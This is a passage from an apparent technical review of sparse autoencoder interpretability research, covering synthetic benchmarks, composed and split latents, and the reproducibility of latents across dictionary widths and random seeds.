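The first score, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), compares directions. It pairs latents with features one to one, choosing the pairs that make the total similarity as large as possible, and averages the absolute cosines:

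$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L, N)} \sum_{(i,j)} |w_j \cdot d_i|,$$

where L is the number of latents, N the number of features, $w_j$ a latent's decoder direction and $d_i$ a feature's true direction. Uniqueness is the number of different features that are some latent's closest match, divided by the number of latents. It falls if ten latents all have "dog" as their closest match.

The other scores compare activity. Each latent is scored as a detector for the feature closest to it in direction. Precision (P) is the share of the latent's active inputs on which the feature is present, and recall (R) is the share of the feature's inputs on which the latent is active. The F1 score combines them as 2PR/(P + R).

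Composed latents lower some of these scores but not others. In the table, a third of blue things are square, "snake" makes up a tenth of words starting with S, and all directions are perpendicular.

| Latent | Cosine with closest feature | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Blue", learned correctly | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Blue square", active only on blue squares | 0.71 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
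| "Starts with S", silent on "snake" because of absorption | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| "Blue", active at the right times but with half as much of another feature in its direction | 0.89 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Inferring the cause from the scores is harder, because the benchmark measures how far a latent is from its feature but not what else the latent contains. A cosine of 0.71 could come from an equal mixture of two features, or from one feature plus traces of fifty others.

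### Good features with poor reconstruction

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random seeds for each. Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features best, with F1 peaking at about 0.88 and MCC at about 0.78, even though they reconstructed the activations poorly. MP-SAEs, which choose latents one at a time by matching pursuit, reconstructed the activations best but had poor MCC and F1. JumpReLU SAEs, which learn an activation threshold for each latent, scored about the same as BatchTopK SAEs on most metrics.

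A linear detector can exceed an F1 of 0.88 on this data. Linear probes trained with the true labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. Changing the L0 doesn't close the gap, because a higher L0 raised recall but lowered precision, and no setting made both nearly perfect.

The benchmark may slightly overstate how well Matryoshka SAEs perform. Their nested dictionaries had 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 latents, and the levels of the planted trees had 128, 512, 2,048 and 8,192 features. The smallest dictionary therefore had exactly enough latents for the roots, which are also the most common features. However, Matryoshka SAEs also came first on a forest with two children per parent and six levels below the root, so the match in sizes doesn't fully explain their lead.

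To find out why MP-SAEs reconstruct so well, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the features the same. Fewer dimensions mean more overlap between directions. As expected, more overlap made reconstruction worse for the other SAEs. It improved reconstruction for MP-SAEs but lowered their MCC and F1, because they were using accidental overlaps between directions to fit the activations.

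According to the chance-level formula for meta-SAEs, an encoder that could pick 25 of 4,096 random directions to suit each input could explain up to about 80% of a random vector in 256 dimensions, but only about 24% in 1,536. An MP-SAE's encoder searches for such chance matches at every step, while an ordinary single-pass encoder is much less able to exploit them. The earlier finding that MP-SAEs reconstruct language model activations better than their competitors is therefore questionable, at least as evidence about features.

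Stronger correlations between features had a similar but milder effect. Explained variance rose for most types of SAE while F1 fell slightly, which is consistent with SAEs mixing correlated features to reduce their error. The number of hidden factors behind the correlations made almost no difference.

### Other planted data, other winners

MP-SAE did best in the test introduced with it, so the choice of planted data can decide the ranking. On a third planted-data design, from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, yet another method did best.

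| Design | Features and dimensions | Structure | Best at recovering features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 16,384 in 768 | Trees, weak correlations, random directions | Matryoshka |
| *From Flat to Hierarchical* | 20 in 20 | Small trees, siblings with similar directions | MP-SAE |
| *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* | 3,200 in 100 | None, all features independent | TopK |

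In the third design, the SAEs had one latent per feature and the correct L0 of 20. A feature counted as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. When all features were equally common, TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK SAEs recovered three out of 3,200. The two differ only in that TopK allows exactly 20 active latents on each input, while BatchTopK allows an average of 20. When some features were more common than others, as is realistic, TopK SAEs recovered 43%, and the SAEs recovered almost only the most common features. Matryoshka SAEs did far worse than TopK SAEs in both cases.

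Those features were also far more crowded. In 100 dimensions, a typical feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.4 with its closest neighbour among the 3,199 others, compared with about 0.15 in SynthSAEBench. Because the features don't form trees, nesting the dictionaries has no obvious benefit.

Of the three designs, SynthSAEBench agrees best with results from language models, where Matryoshka SAEs also detect concepts well and MP-SAEs detect them poorly despite accurate reconstruction. This agreement is modest evidence in the benchmark's favour, since both results were known before it came out.

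### Agents that tune the encoder

Training an SAE on this data takes about 20 minutes on one GPU, so it is suitable for automated research. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, Chanin (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 run experiments in a loop to raise the benchmark scores. F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight and to 0.97 within another day, with some suggestions from Chanin. MCC rose from 0.78 to 0.84.

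One of the changes came from a 2010 paper on sparse coding that Claude found by itself. The encoder makes a first guess, checks what the guess fails to reconstruct, and corrects itself once. If h is the list of scores from which the encoder selects active latents, f the first selection and x the activation (after subtracting the constant), the correction is

$$h' = h + 0.3\, W^{\text{enc}}\,(x - W^{\text{dec}} f),$$

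and the encoder then selects again using h′. One correction worked best. With more than three, the SAE explained more variance but tracked the true features less well, much like an MP-SAE.

In a reply to the post, Bussmann wrote that his own Claude agents had reached an F1 of 0.989 on the same task two weeks earlier. Their method leaves training alone. For each active latent, it calculates

$$d_i \cdot (r + f_i d_i),$$

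where r is the reconstruction error, $f_i$ the latent's activation and $d_i$ its direction. The bracket is what would be left unexplained without that latent. If the latent's direction barely matches it, the latent wasn't helping, and the method switches it off. About a third of active latents go this way.

Both scores come from tuning directly on the benchmark. A reader objected that agents can try so many ideas that some will look good by luck, and Chanin agreed that this probably explained part of the gain. His attempts to confirm the improvements on language models have been inconclusive, and the correction step with a weight of 0.3 seems to break on them. Bussmann had not tried his method on language models.

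For composition, the more interesting number is MCC, which compares the latents' directions with the true ones and barely changed. The latents were active at almost exactly the right times, but their directions were still well off. Chanin had trained a 4,096-latent decoder on the true strengths of the features, which amounts to having a perfect encoder, and its MCC was still only about 0.87. Hedging explains this, since three quarters of the features have no latent of their own. Suppose a parent always occurs with one of four equally common children, all as strong as the parent, and none of the children has a latent. The best direction for the parent's latent then includes a quarter as much of each child as of the parent, and its cosine with the true direction is 0.89.

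Such a latent is composed in its direction but not in its activation. A meta-SAE or matching pursuit could correctly find the children in its direction, and a researcher could then wrongly conclude that the latent detects several features at once. This may be the normal case in a narrow dictionary.

### Checking the standard benchmarks

Claims about which SAE learns better features often rest on SAEBench, a standard set of tests that use language models. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) used the planted data to check three of these tests. Chanin ran synthetic versions of them on 35 SAEs of five types and on a "perfect oracle" with 4,096 true directions and exact activations. A useful test should rank the SAEs in roughly the same order as MCC or F1 does.

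- *Sparse probing* trains a classifier on a few latents to detect a property.
- *Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) removes the latents most important to a classifier for one class, and measures how much more this harms that classifier than those for related classes.
- *Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) trains a classifier on examples in which two properties always occur together, removes the latents linked to the unwanted property, and measures how much of the bias disappears.

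The table gives rank correlations with MCC, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse. Sparse probing used 1, 4 and 16 latents, and the other two used 10, 100 and 500.

| Test | Fewest latents | Middle | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of features | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| TPP | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
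| TPP, features too rare to have a latent | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing does best. This supports the earlier trial on Gemma 2 2B, in which MP-SAEs did poorly on this kind of test. TPP with ten latents, the usual setting, is unrelated to MCC, and it tracks MCC better on features the SAEs were not expected to learn than on those they were. SCR gave the oracle a lower score than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, and with many latents it gives worse dictionaries higher scores. On Gemma 2 2B, TPP and SCR scores with 500 latents also got worse as SAEs trained for longer. Chanin recommends against using either metric.

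Even sparse probing reveals little about composition. Probes using 16 latents detected single features with over 99% accuracy for almost every trained SAE, although MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A probe can combine several latents, so it can recover "blue" from "blue square", "blue circle" and "blue triangle" without loss. If the probe used only one latent and had to detect a combination such as "blue square", a composed latent would even help.

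Chanin did not check SAEBench's absorption score, reasoning that it measures one specific failure rather than general quality. The score that comes closest to measuring composition is therefore among those nobody has validated this way.

### Wrong directions or wrong activations?

An SAE can fail because its dictionary has the wrong directions or because its encoder activates the wrong latents. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) separated these two failures by planting features and withholding some combinations of them from training. With three features, for example, the training data might include the first with the second and the second with the third, but never the first with the third.

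Withheld combinations are a natural test for composed latents. Suppose an SAE trains on eight of the nine coloured shapes and then meets a blue triangle. A dictionary with separate colours and shapes needs only "blue" and "triangle". A dictionary with one latent for each of the eight pairs would need

$$\text{blue triangle} = \text{blue square} + \text{red triangle} - \text{red square},$$

and an SAE's activations can't be negative. The composed dictionary reconstructs all its training data perfectly and fails on the first new combination.

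Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared SAEs with FISTA, a standard algorithm that finds a sparse set of activations for each input through repeated small corrections instead of in a single pass. FISTA needs a dictionary, so they could give it the true one, the SAE's, or one learned by classical methods. They tried between 50 and 10,000 features.

With the true dictionary, FISTA recovered the features' activations almost perfectly at every size. A classifier trained on its output was about 97% accurate on the withheld combinations, so the task is solvable. With the SAE's dictionary, FISTA did not do meaningfully better than the SAE's own encoder, even when it started from the encoder's output. Many of the learned directions were wrong, and no choice of activations could correct for that.

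The classical method alternates between finding activations with FISTA and updating the directions to fit them. With up to 500 features, it reached 92% accuracy on the withheld combinations, compared with 83% for a linear probe. With 5,000 features, its directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones. More data helped the classical method at small scale, where about 1,000 examples were enough to recover 100 features almost perfectly. More data did not close the gap for SAEs.

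The Claude agents gained most by improving the encoder, which seems to conflict with these results, but the benchmark SAEs already had directions with an average cosine near 0.8. A better encoder can make latents activate at the right times if the dictionary is roughly right, but it can't do this if the dictionary is badly wrong. The agents' first method also changed the encoder during training, which can improve the dictionary.

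A learned direction can also be wrong without being a combination of true ones. Barin-Pacela and colleagues measured how far the learned directions were from the true ones, not whether they were sums of a few true ones. They could not repeat the central test on language models because no public data set withholds known combinations of concepts. On eight ordinary text classification tasks with Gemma 2 2B, classical dictionary learning averaged 95.8% accuracy, compared with 94.6% for a TopK SAE and 95.6% for a probe on the raw activations.

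### What the planted data leave out

All of these data sets assume that features are directions and that activations are sums of them. None contains anything like the circle of weekdays. In SynthSAEBench, the directions are random, so "greyhound" is no more similar to "poodle" than to "Tuesday". Sibling features in real models often have similar directions, which would make them harder to tell apart. Nobody knows what number of features, depth of trees or strength of correlation would match a real model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge these limits and add that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to include.

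For composition, the most important omission is that a planted child's direction does not contain its parent's. By the "greyhound" identity, this is partly a choice of notation, but the scores depend on which version of the child's direction counts as correct. An SAE that learned "greyhound + dog" would have a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the planted "greyhound" and score lower, even if that is how a language model represents greyhounds.

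*HiPACE* covers the opposite case. Its children have directions u = v + αr, where v is shared by the whole family and r is the child's own part. If k children are present, a dictionary of children describes the input perfectly with k active latents. A dictionary with only v needs one active latent but has a squared error of α²k. With a cost of λ per active latent, the shared direction is cheaper when

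$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

For α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 with two children present and 0.33 with four. A direct comparison of the costs on simulated data matched this formula in all 30 settings, which mainly confirms the algebra. Trained TopK SAEs are a better test, and they switched close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, they kept a latent for the shared direction and latents for the children's own parts, which is arguably the decomposition one would want.

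Success on planted data also may not carry over to text. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested whether an input with two features activates the same latents as the two features do separately. A composed latent, such as one for "blue square" that replaces the "blue" and "square" latents, would break this pattern. The pattern mostly held for sufficiently wide SAEs on planted data, but not on text. Adding adjectives to a noun, as in "yellow shovel", turned off some of the latents active on "shovel" alone. Composed latents could explain this, but so could the language model, which may represent "shovel" differently when it follows "yellow".

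### A test for the detectors

SynthSAEBench scores SAEs, not the methods meant to find parts inside their latents. No published benchmark appears to score those methods, but SynthSAEBench's data would make such a test fairly easy to build.

In the simplest version, which needs no training, a researcher would assemble a dictionary by hand from the planted directions, making some latents single features and others known mixtures. Building the mixtures is safer than looking for them in a trained SAE. With 16,384 planted directions in 768 dimensions, any learned direction can be written as a sum of planted ones in many different ways, so there would be no clear correct decomposition to check the methods against.

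| Latent in the assembled dictionary | Correct answer | Likely source of error |
|---|---|---|
| A + B, with A and B also in the dictionary | A and B | Other mixtures that contain A or B |
| A + B, with A and B only in other mixtures | A and B | The parts are missing from the list of candidates |
| A + B, with A and B in no other latent | A and B | A meta-SAE gains nothing by learning the parts separately |
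| Child + parent, with the parent's latent silent on the child's inputs | Child and parent | The two latents are never active together |
| A with a fifth as much B | A and a little B | The method stops before it reaches B |
| Near-copy of A | No parts | High cosine |
| A alone | No parts | Chance overlap with other directions |

Each detector would then return a list of parts for every latent. Precision is the share of listed parts that are correct, and recall is the share of true parts that are listed. If a method breaks "blue square" into "blue", "square" and "Ireland", its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.67. The test also needs a rule for when a meta-latent counts as a planted feature. Peng and colleagues offer two, which could serve as separate scores. A direction counts as recovered if its cosine similarity with the true one is high enough, and an activation counts as recovered if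 some threshold on the latent predicts the feature's presence with a high enough F1.

Latents that represent a single feature matter as much as mixtures when testing a detector. If 5% of latents are mixtures, and the detector flags all of them along with 10% of the single-feature latents, only about a third of the flagged latents would be mixtures.

The test would be too easy if the candidates were the planted directions themselves, because orthogonal matching pursuit would be certain to split any exact sum of two. Tropp's guarantee requires the cosine between any two candidates to be below 0.33, and the closest pair among 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.22. A fair test would use only candidates available to a researcher, which are the other latents in the dictionary or those of another SAE trained on the same data.

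Varying the share of mixtures would also help interpret existing results. Bussmann and colleagues found a 13-point gap in meta-SAE scores between BatchTopK and Matryoshka dictionaries, but nobody knows how many composed latents account for it. Running the same meta-SAE on assembled dictionaries with 0%, 10% and 50% mixtures would show whether such a gap is large, and how high a dictionary with no mixtures scores.

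A second version would train SAEs on planted data and let them form their own mixtures. The standard settings would produce few combinations of unrelated features, because those features are only weakly correlated. The researcher would need to plant pairs that often occur together and train the SAE under conditions that favor merging them, such as an L0 that is slightly too low. This would deliberately create a latent like "blue square", which Leask and colleagues use as their model of a composed latent, in a dictionary where the meta-SAE must also be applied to thousands of other latents.

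## Do composed elements separate in larger dictionaries?

In a real model, nobody can check a latent against planted features, but researchers can train SAEs of several widths on the same activations and track how the latent changes. Two groups have done this and drawn nearly opposite conclusions. Leask and colleagues argue that larger SAEs merge simple latents into composed ones, as in the step from six coloured-shape latents to nine. Peng and colleagues argue that composed latents result from a dictionary that is too small or too sparse, and that they separate into atoms once the dictionary is large enough and enough latents can be active at once.

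### Stitching two SAEs together

An SAE's reconstruction is a sum with one term per latent, so a researcher can move a latent from one SAE to another and see how the error changes. Leask and colleagues call this stitching. Given a smaller and a larger SAE for the same layer, it works like this:

1. For each latent in the larger SAE, find its highest decoder cosine with any latent in the smaller one.
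2. If that cosine is below a threshold, label the latent "novel". Otherwise, label it a "reconstruction latent".
3. Add the novel latents to the smaller SAE one at a time. Each keeps its own encoder weights, so it is active on the same inputs as before.
4. Link each reconstruction latent to every latent in the smaller SAE with which its cosine is above the threshold. For each connected group, remove the smaller SAE's latents and insert the larger SAE's.

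If S is the set of latents kept from the smaller SAE and T the set taken from the larger one, the stitched reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i \in S} f_i(x)\, d_i + \sum_{j \in T} g_j(x)\, e_j,$$

where b is a weighted average of the two SAEs' constant vectors, which are almost identical.

Bussmann and Leask (2024) first reported the experiment behind this threshold in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*. They separately added each latent of a 1,536-latent SAE for GPT-2 Small to a 768-latent SAE. Latents with a cosine below about 0.7 almost always reduced the error. Latents above that tended to increase it, because the smaller SAE already represented the same information and adding them counted it twice. For two Gemma 2 2B SAEs, the threshold was about 0.4.

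By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents (43%) were novel, and adding them all cut the smaller SAE's squared error by almost 10%. One novel latent was active on "make sure", and the closest latents in the smaller SAE had cosines of only about 0.3 with it. On inputs where it was active, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than on other inputs, while the larger SAE's was only 0.29 higher. Leask and colleagues found that between SAEs of the same width, only 6% of latents lacked a counterpart, so most of the 43% comes from the change in width.

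Adding novel latents and then swapping the rest enlarged the SAEs in steps, from 768 latents to 12,288 on GPT-2 and from 16,384 to 32,768 on Gemma. Swaps almost always lowered the L0, though most slightly raised the error. Across all eight GPT-2 SAEs, the error fell from 2.72 at the smallest width to 1.14 at 98,304 latents. For the two Gemma SAEs, it fell from 1.72 to 1.59.

The evidence for merging is that some reconstruction latents were similar to several latents in the smaller SAE. The coloured shapes would produce this pattern too, because "blue square" has a cosine similarity of 0.707 with both "blue" and "square", just above the threshold. All fifteen latents therefore form one connected group. Replacing the six simple latents with the nine composed ones halves the L0 and leaves the error unchanged.

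But this case only barely meets the threshold. A latent made of three equal, perpendicular parts has a cosine of 0.58 with each, so it counts as novel even if the smaller SAE contains all three parts. The Einstein latent, whose cosines with the 3,072-latent SAE were all below 0.4, would also count as novel. The novel group can therefore contain both new information and combinations of several pieces of old information.

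Bussmann and Leask also combined the novel latents from several SAEs into one SAE and retrained the decoder. With 40,214 latents, this SAE reconstructed activations better than the ordinary one with 98,304, but it used far more latents at once. A version with 10,485 latents had an L0 of 109.7, compared with 44.1 for an ordinary SAE with 12,288. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a higher L0 would reduce the error anyway, but it does suggest that wide SAEs use many of their latents to keep L0 low.

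### The atomic theory

Peng and colleagues start from a formal version of the linear representation hypothesis. If f(x) is the model's representation of input x, then

$$f(x) = A z(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\, a_i.$$

The M directions $a_i$ are the atoms, and the strengths $z_i(x)$ are never negative. At most K of them are non-zero for any input. The directions also have to be distinct enough that different combinations of K features never look alike. Formally, for some fixed γ above zero,

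$$\lVert A v \rVert \ge \gamma \lVert v \rVert$$

for every v with at most 2K non-zero entries.

Their first theorem covers any dictionary that reproduces f exactly and satisfies the same condition. Such a dictionary needs at least K active latents. If it has the same M and K, it must be A, up to the order of the atoms. If it has fewer than M latents, it must sometimes use at least 2K of them at once.

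The theorem assumes that every set of K features occurs together and that their strengths vary freely. The nine coloured shapes meet neither condition, so they are not a counterexample, even though they need only one active latent instead of two. To meet the first condition, some inputs would have to be both blue and red. To meet the second, the strengths of "blue" and "square" would have to vary independently, so that blue squares fill a plane, which no finite list of single directions can cover. The theorem therefore rules out composed dictionaries only where the data are much richer than in the example that raised concern about them.

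The second theorem, which they call the recovery principle, covers dictionaries that are too small and only approximately right. Let $p_i$ be the fraction of inputs on which feature i is present, and let T(m) be the sum of these fractions over all features except the m most common. A dictionary with m latents recovers feature i if

$$p_i \ge C\, T(m)$$

for some constant C. Recovery means that one latent has nearly the right direction and is active at nearly the right times. As m grows, T(m) shrinks, so the dictionary should recover more and more features, starting with the most common, and keep them. Peng and colleagues explain the idea with someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day. A single word for the pair would be economical, but describing a tree elsewhere would then take a second word meaning "no sidewalk".

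A third theorem extends this to families in which a parent always appears with exactly one of two children. It guarantees latents that are active at the right times for the parent and both children, but it doesn't guarantee the right directions, because a child's direction can absorb part of its parent's.

They proved restricted versions themselves, used AI to prove the final ones and verified the results in the proof-checking language Lean. The mathematics is therefore secure, and what matters is whether the assumptions fit trained SAEs:

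| Assumption in the recovery principle | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Any feature is often present without any other given feature (relaxed for families) | Features that always occur together |
| Every input has exactly K features, and the SAE may use K latents | SAEs with stricter sparsity |
| The learned dictionary also meets the γ condition | Dictionaries that contain "blue", "square" and "blue square" |
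| The SAE's error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible | SAEs that get stuck in training |

The theorem's third assumption, the γ condition, excludes dictionaries that contain a composed latent alongside its parts, which is one of the main cases a detector is supposed to find. For example, if the latents for blue, square and blue square are all in the dictionary, then blue + square − √2 × blue square = 0, which violates the condition.

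The constant C is also enormous, above 10¹⁸⁰ when the proof is worked through for K = 8, so the inequality fails for every feature unless the omitted features practically never occur. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is weak, and SAEs do far better than it in their simulations. With eight features active at a time and the correct L0, 94–96% of latents had a match in every larger SAE, judged by when and how strongly they were active. The theorem is best read as a reason to expect the pattern, which experiments have to confirm.

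### A theory that points the other way

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) reaches a different conclusion for the best possible dictionaries under an L1 penalty. In these dictionaries, no latent is active only when another is. So even a very large one can't have both a "dog" latent that is active for every dog and a "greyhound" latent that is active only for greyhounds. As the dictionary grows without limit, it ends up with a separate latent for every ray in the data, meaning every set of activations that point in the same direction.

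The two theories are compatible because they describe different kinds of sparsity. An L1 penalty penalizes all activation, so merging a child with its parent always reduces the penalty. A fixed limit of K active latents adds no penalty below the limit, so an SAE with room for both latents gains nothing by merging them. Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs had an L1 penalty, and Peng and colleagues' SAEs had a fixed limit, which could explain part of their disagreement.

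Both theories describe dictionaries at or near the optimum, which trained SAEs may not reach. Alexis D. (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on synthetic data to see when they would merge features that occur together. None merged them, and none recovered the full dictionary. Reconstruction was almost perfect, but a typical latent's cosine with the closest true feature was only 0.5 to 0.7, and about ten times too many latents were active. Another 3,300 SAEs, trained with a more standard method, behaved the same way.

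### Do latents persist as the dictionary grows?

Peng and colleagues tested their theory on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 (3,072 dimensions) and the open model llama-embed-nemotron-8b (4,096 dimensions). The SAEs had between 512 and 131,072 latents, and L0 increased with width, from 32 to 64 to 128.

If the recovery principle holds, many latents in a small SAE should reappear in every larger one. A latent counted as persistent if it had a one-to-one match, with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7, in each larger SAE. They then retrained some of the smaller SAEs with an L0 of 128:

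| Width | Gemini, original L0 | Gemini, L0 of 128 | Nemotron, original L0 | Nemotron, L0 of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2% | 43.2% | 50.6% | 41.0% |
| 4,096 | 72.6% | 58.7% | 69.4% | 63.6% |
| 32,768 | 48.5% | 39.3% | 38.9% | 41.5% |

About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent SAEs persisted in larger SAEs, more than one would expect if larger SAEs replaced every latent with finer ones. Common latents were more likely to persist than rare ones, as the theory predicts.

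However, a latent that has split can pass this test. In Peng and colleagues' own "pet" example, a larger SAE replaces the family latent with "pet + dog", "pet + cat" and so on. With n equally common children, and perpendicular directions of equal strength, the cosine between the old latent and any of the new ones is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{n}\right)},$$

which is 0.87 for two children and never falls below 0.707. At a threshold of 0.7, the family latent would always count as persistent, although no latent in the larger SAE is active on all pets.

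Comparing activations is a better test, because when a latent splits into three children, the correlation between its activity and a child's falls to about 0.58. By this measure, 59.7% of the 4,096 Gemini latents and 66.4% of the Nemotron latents persisted. Most latents therefore seem to keep their activation patterns as well as their directions, though a far smaller share do so than in the simulations.

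The second test was whether SAEs trained on different texts learn the same latents. Peng and colleagues used five collections, two of which were split by whether their data came from Wikipedia. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched across pairs of SAEs with 16,384 latents, compared with at most 15%, and typically about 1%, for principal component analysis (PCA). PCA is a weak comparison, though, because a small change in the data can rotate its directions a great deal.

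The third test used hierarchies with known labels and identified the single latent that best detected each category. The hierarchies were the first letters of 200,000 English words, the continents and countries of 69,182 cities, and the classification of 123,495 species. At every level, the average F1 score was highest at a width of 65,536 or 131,072, so the largest SAEs were best at detecting both parents and children. However, no SAE had a latent that reliably detected a city's continent unless the text included a question such as "what continent is Paris in".

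Leask and colleagues found a less regular pattern in GPT-2. When they used single latents to classify text in eight data sets, the effect of dictionary width on accuracy varied across them. L0 stayed nearly constant as their dictionaries grew, whereas it quadrupled in Peng and colleagues' dictionaries.

### The letter "a"

Some parent latents got worse in medium-sized SAEs and recovered in larger ones. Peng and colleagues call this mesoscale feature splitting, and their clearest example is the latent for words that start with "a". They wrote the relevant latents of smaller SAEs as weighted sums of latents from the largest SAE, then measured how many words with each two-letter prefix activated them:

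| Width and L0 | Direction | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512, L0 of 32 | 0.91 a + 0.11 as + 0.08 ab + 0.03 ap + 0.02 ah | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048, L0 of 32 | 0.92 a + 0.10 ah | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| | 0.85 ab + 0.36 a | 0% | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| | 0.84 ap + 0.34 a | 0% | 0% | 89% | 0% |
| | 0.79 as + 0.36 a | 3% | 0% | 0% | 78% |
| 131,072, L0 of 128 | a | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |
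| | ah | 87% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | ab | 0% | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| | ap | 0% | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| | as | 3% | 0% | 0% | 77% |

With 512 latents, one latent covers nearly every "a" word. With 2,048, there are separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as", each containing some of the "a" direction. The general latent is now inactive on most words with those prefixes, an effect called feature absorption, but it still covers every "ah" word, for which the table has no separate latent. With 131,072 latents, the general latent covers almost every "a" word again, and the specific ones are active alongside it.

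The general latent's direction hardly changes between the first two widths (0.91 and 0.92 of "a"). Comparing directions would therefore count it as persistent, even though it no longer activates on about three quarters of the "ab" words.

The fit for the directions in the table used 23 latents from the largest SAE, but the table lists only positive amounts of five of them, leaving out any negative coefficients and contributions from other prefixes. The largest SAE's own latents come out as pure "a" or "ab" by construction, because the fit expresses every direction in terms of them. The activation percentages don't have these problems, so they are the stronger evidence that the parent returned.

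The smaller SAEs also had a quarter of the largest one's L0. When Peng and colleagues gave smaller SAEs an L0 of 128, the dip disappeared. They conclude that overly strict sparsity may be the main cause of splitting. This fits Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's toy models, in which setting L0 too low mixed correlated features. The retrained SAEs had 512, 4,096 and 32,768 latents, so there could still be a narrower dip around 2,048. So far, the example supports only the part of the theory that says a parent can vanish because too few latents are allowed to be active. It gives little evidence that a parent vanishes because the dictionary is too small.

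### Different seeds, different latents

We need to know how much two SAEs of the same width differ before we attribute a difference between SAEs to their widths. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the random seed for their initial weights. They counted two latents as shared if they were each other's match in both encoder and decoder, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. The pairs shared 42% of their latents in SAEs with 32,768 latents for Pythia-160M, and 30% in SAEs with 131,072 latents for the larger Llama 3 8B. When they trained nine SAEs for Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight, and many of those had clear meanings.

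Agreement between seeds fell as the SAEs got wider, which doesn't fit well with a theory in which larger SAEs converge on the same atoms. Peng and colleagues saw the same decline. Between two seeds, 91.8% of directions matched at a width of 512, 87.0% at 4,096 and 54.5% at 32,768. The last figure is only slightly above the 48.5% of that SAE's directions that persisted in larger SAEs. Most of the latents that fail to persist at that width might also have disappeared with a new seed, so they provide little evidence about splitting.

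The type of sparsity matters here too. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 with different seeds and compared them with other types of SAE. They called a latent stable if a similar direction appeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if it appeared in at most 5%.

| Type | L0 | Stable | Unstable | Variance explained |
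|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 81.0% | 0.3% | 83.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 61.9% | 5.3% | 86.2% |
| TopK | 64 | 52.2% | 9.8% | 89.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 49.9% | 11.8% | 90.2% |

Paulo and Belrose also found that raising the L0 of a TopK SAE made its latents less reproducible. If strict sparsity were the main thing keeping SAEs from finding the atoms, one might expect a higher L0 to make latents more reproducible. In Peng and colleagues' control, raising the L0 to 128 lowered persistence in five of six cases.

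Some of the disagreement between seeds may be harmless, because SAEs can divide up the same region in different ways. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents were rarer than stable ones, and that removing them had little effect on GPT-2's predictions. Taken together, the unstable latents from one seed occupied much the same part of the space as those from another. In a synthetic test, 20 of 100 planted features lay in a single plane. SAEs found the plane in every run but learned different directions within it, so a typical latent there reappeared in only about a quarter of runs.

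A latent can be stable across seeds without being atomic. If the L1 penalty favours the nine composed latents, training may produce the same nine with every seed. L1 SAEs are the most reproducible type in the table, and Dorrell's theory predicts that parents and children can't coexist in them.

### Which side is made of which?

Leask and colleagues write the latents of a large SAE as sums of simpler directions, which resemble the latents of a small SAE. Peng and colleagues do the reverse, as in the "a" table and the "transform" example. Both decompositions can fit well, because a broad latent is often close to the average of the narrow ones that replace it, and each narrow one is close to the broad one plus a correction.

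The fit does little to settle which latents are compounds, as the days of the week show. In a comment on their post, Bussmann and Leask report that a 768-latent SAE had one weekday latent, while a 49,152-latent SAE had latents for individual days. The weekday direction was close to the mean of the individual-day directions. "Weekday" could therefore be a compound of the seven days, or Monday could be a compound of "weekday" and whatever distinguishes Monday.

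Both readings may be wrong. According to *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), an SAE can't reconstruct a feature accurately without splitting it if the feature has more dimensions than the SAE has active latents to represent it. The weekday circle is two-dimensional, so an SAE that uses only one active latent for it needs a separate direction for each day, even if the model has a single two-dimensional feature. Peng and colleagues answer this kind of objection by arguing that one-dimensional features can produce such shapes if their activations are correlated.

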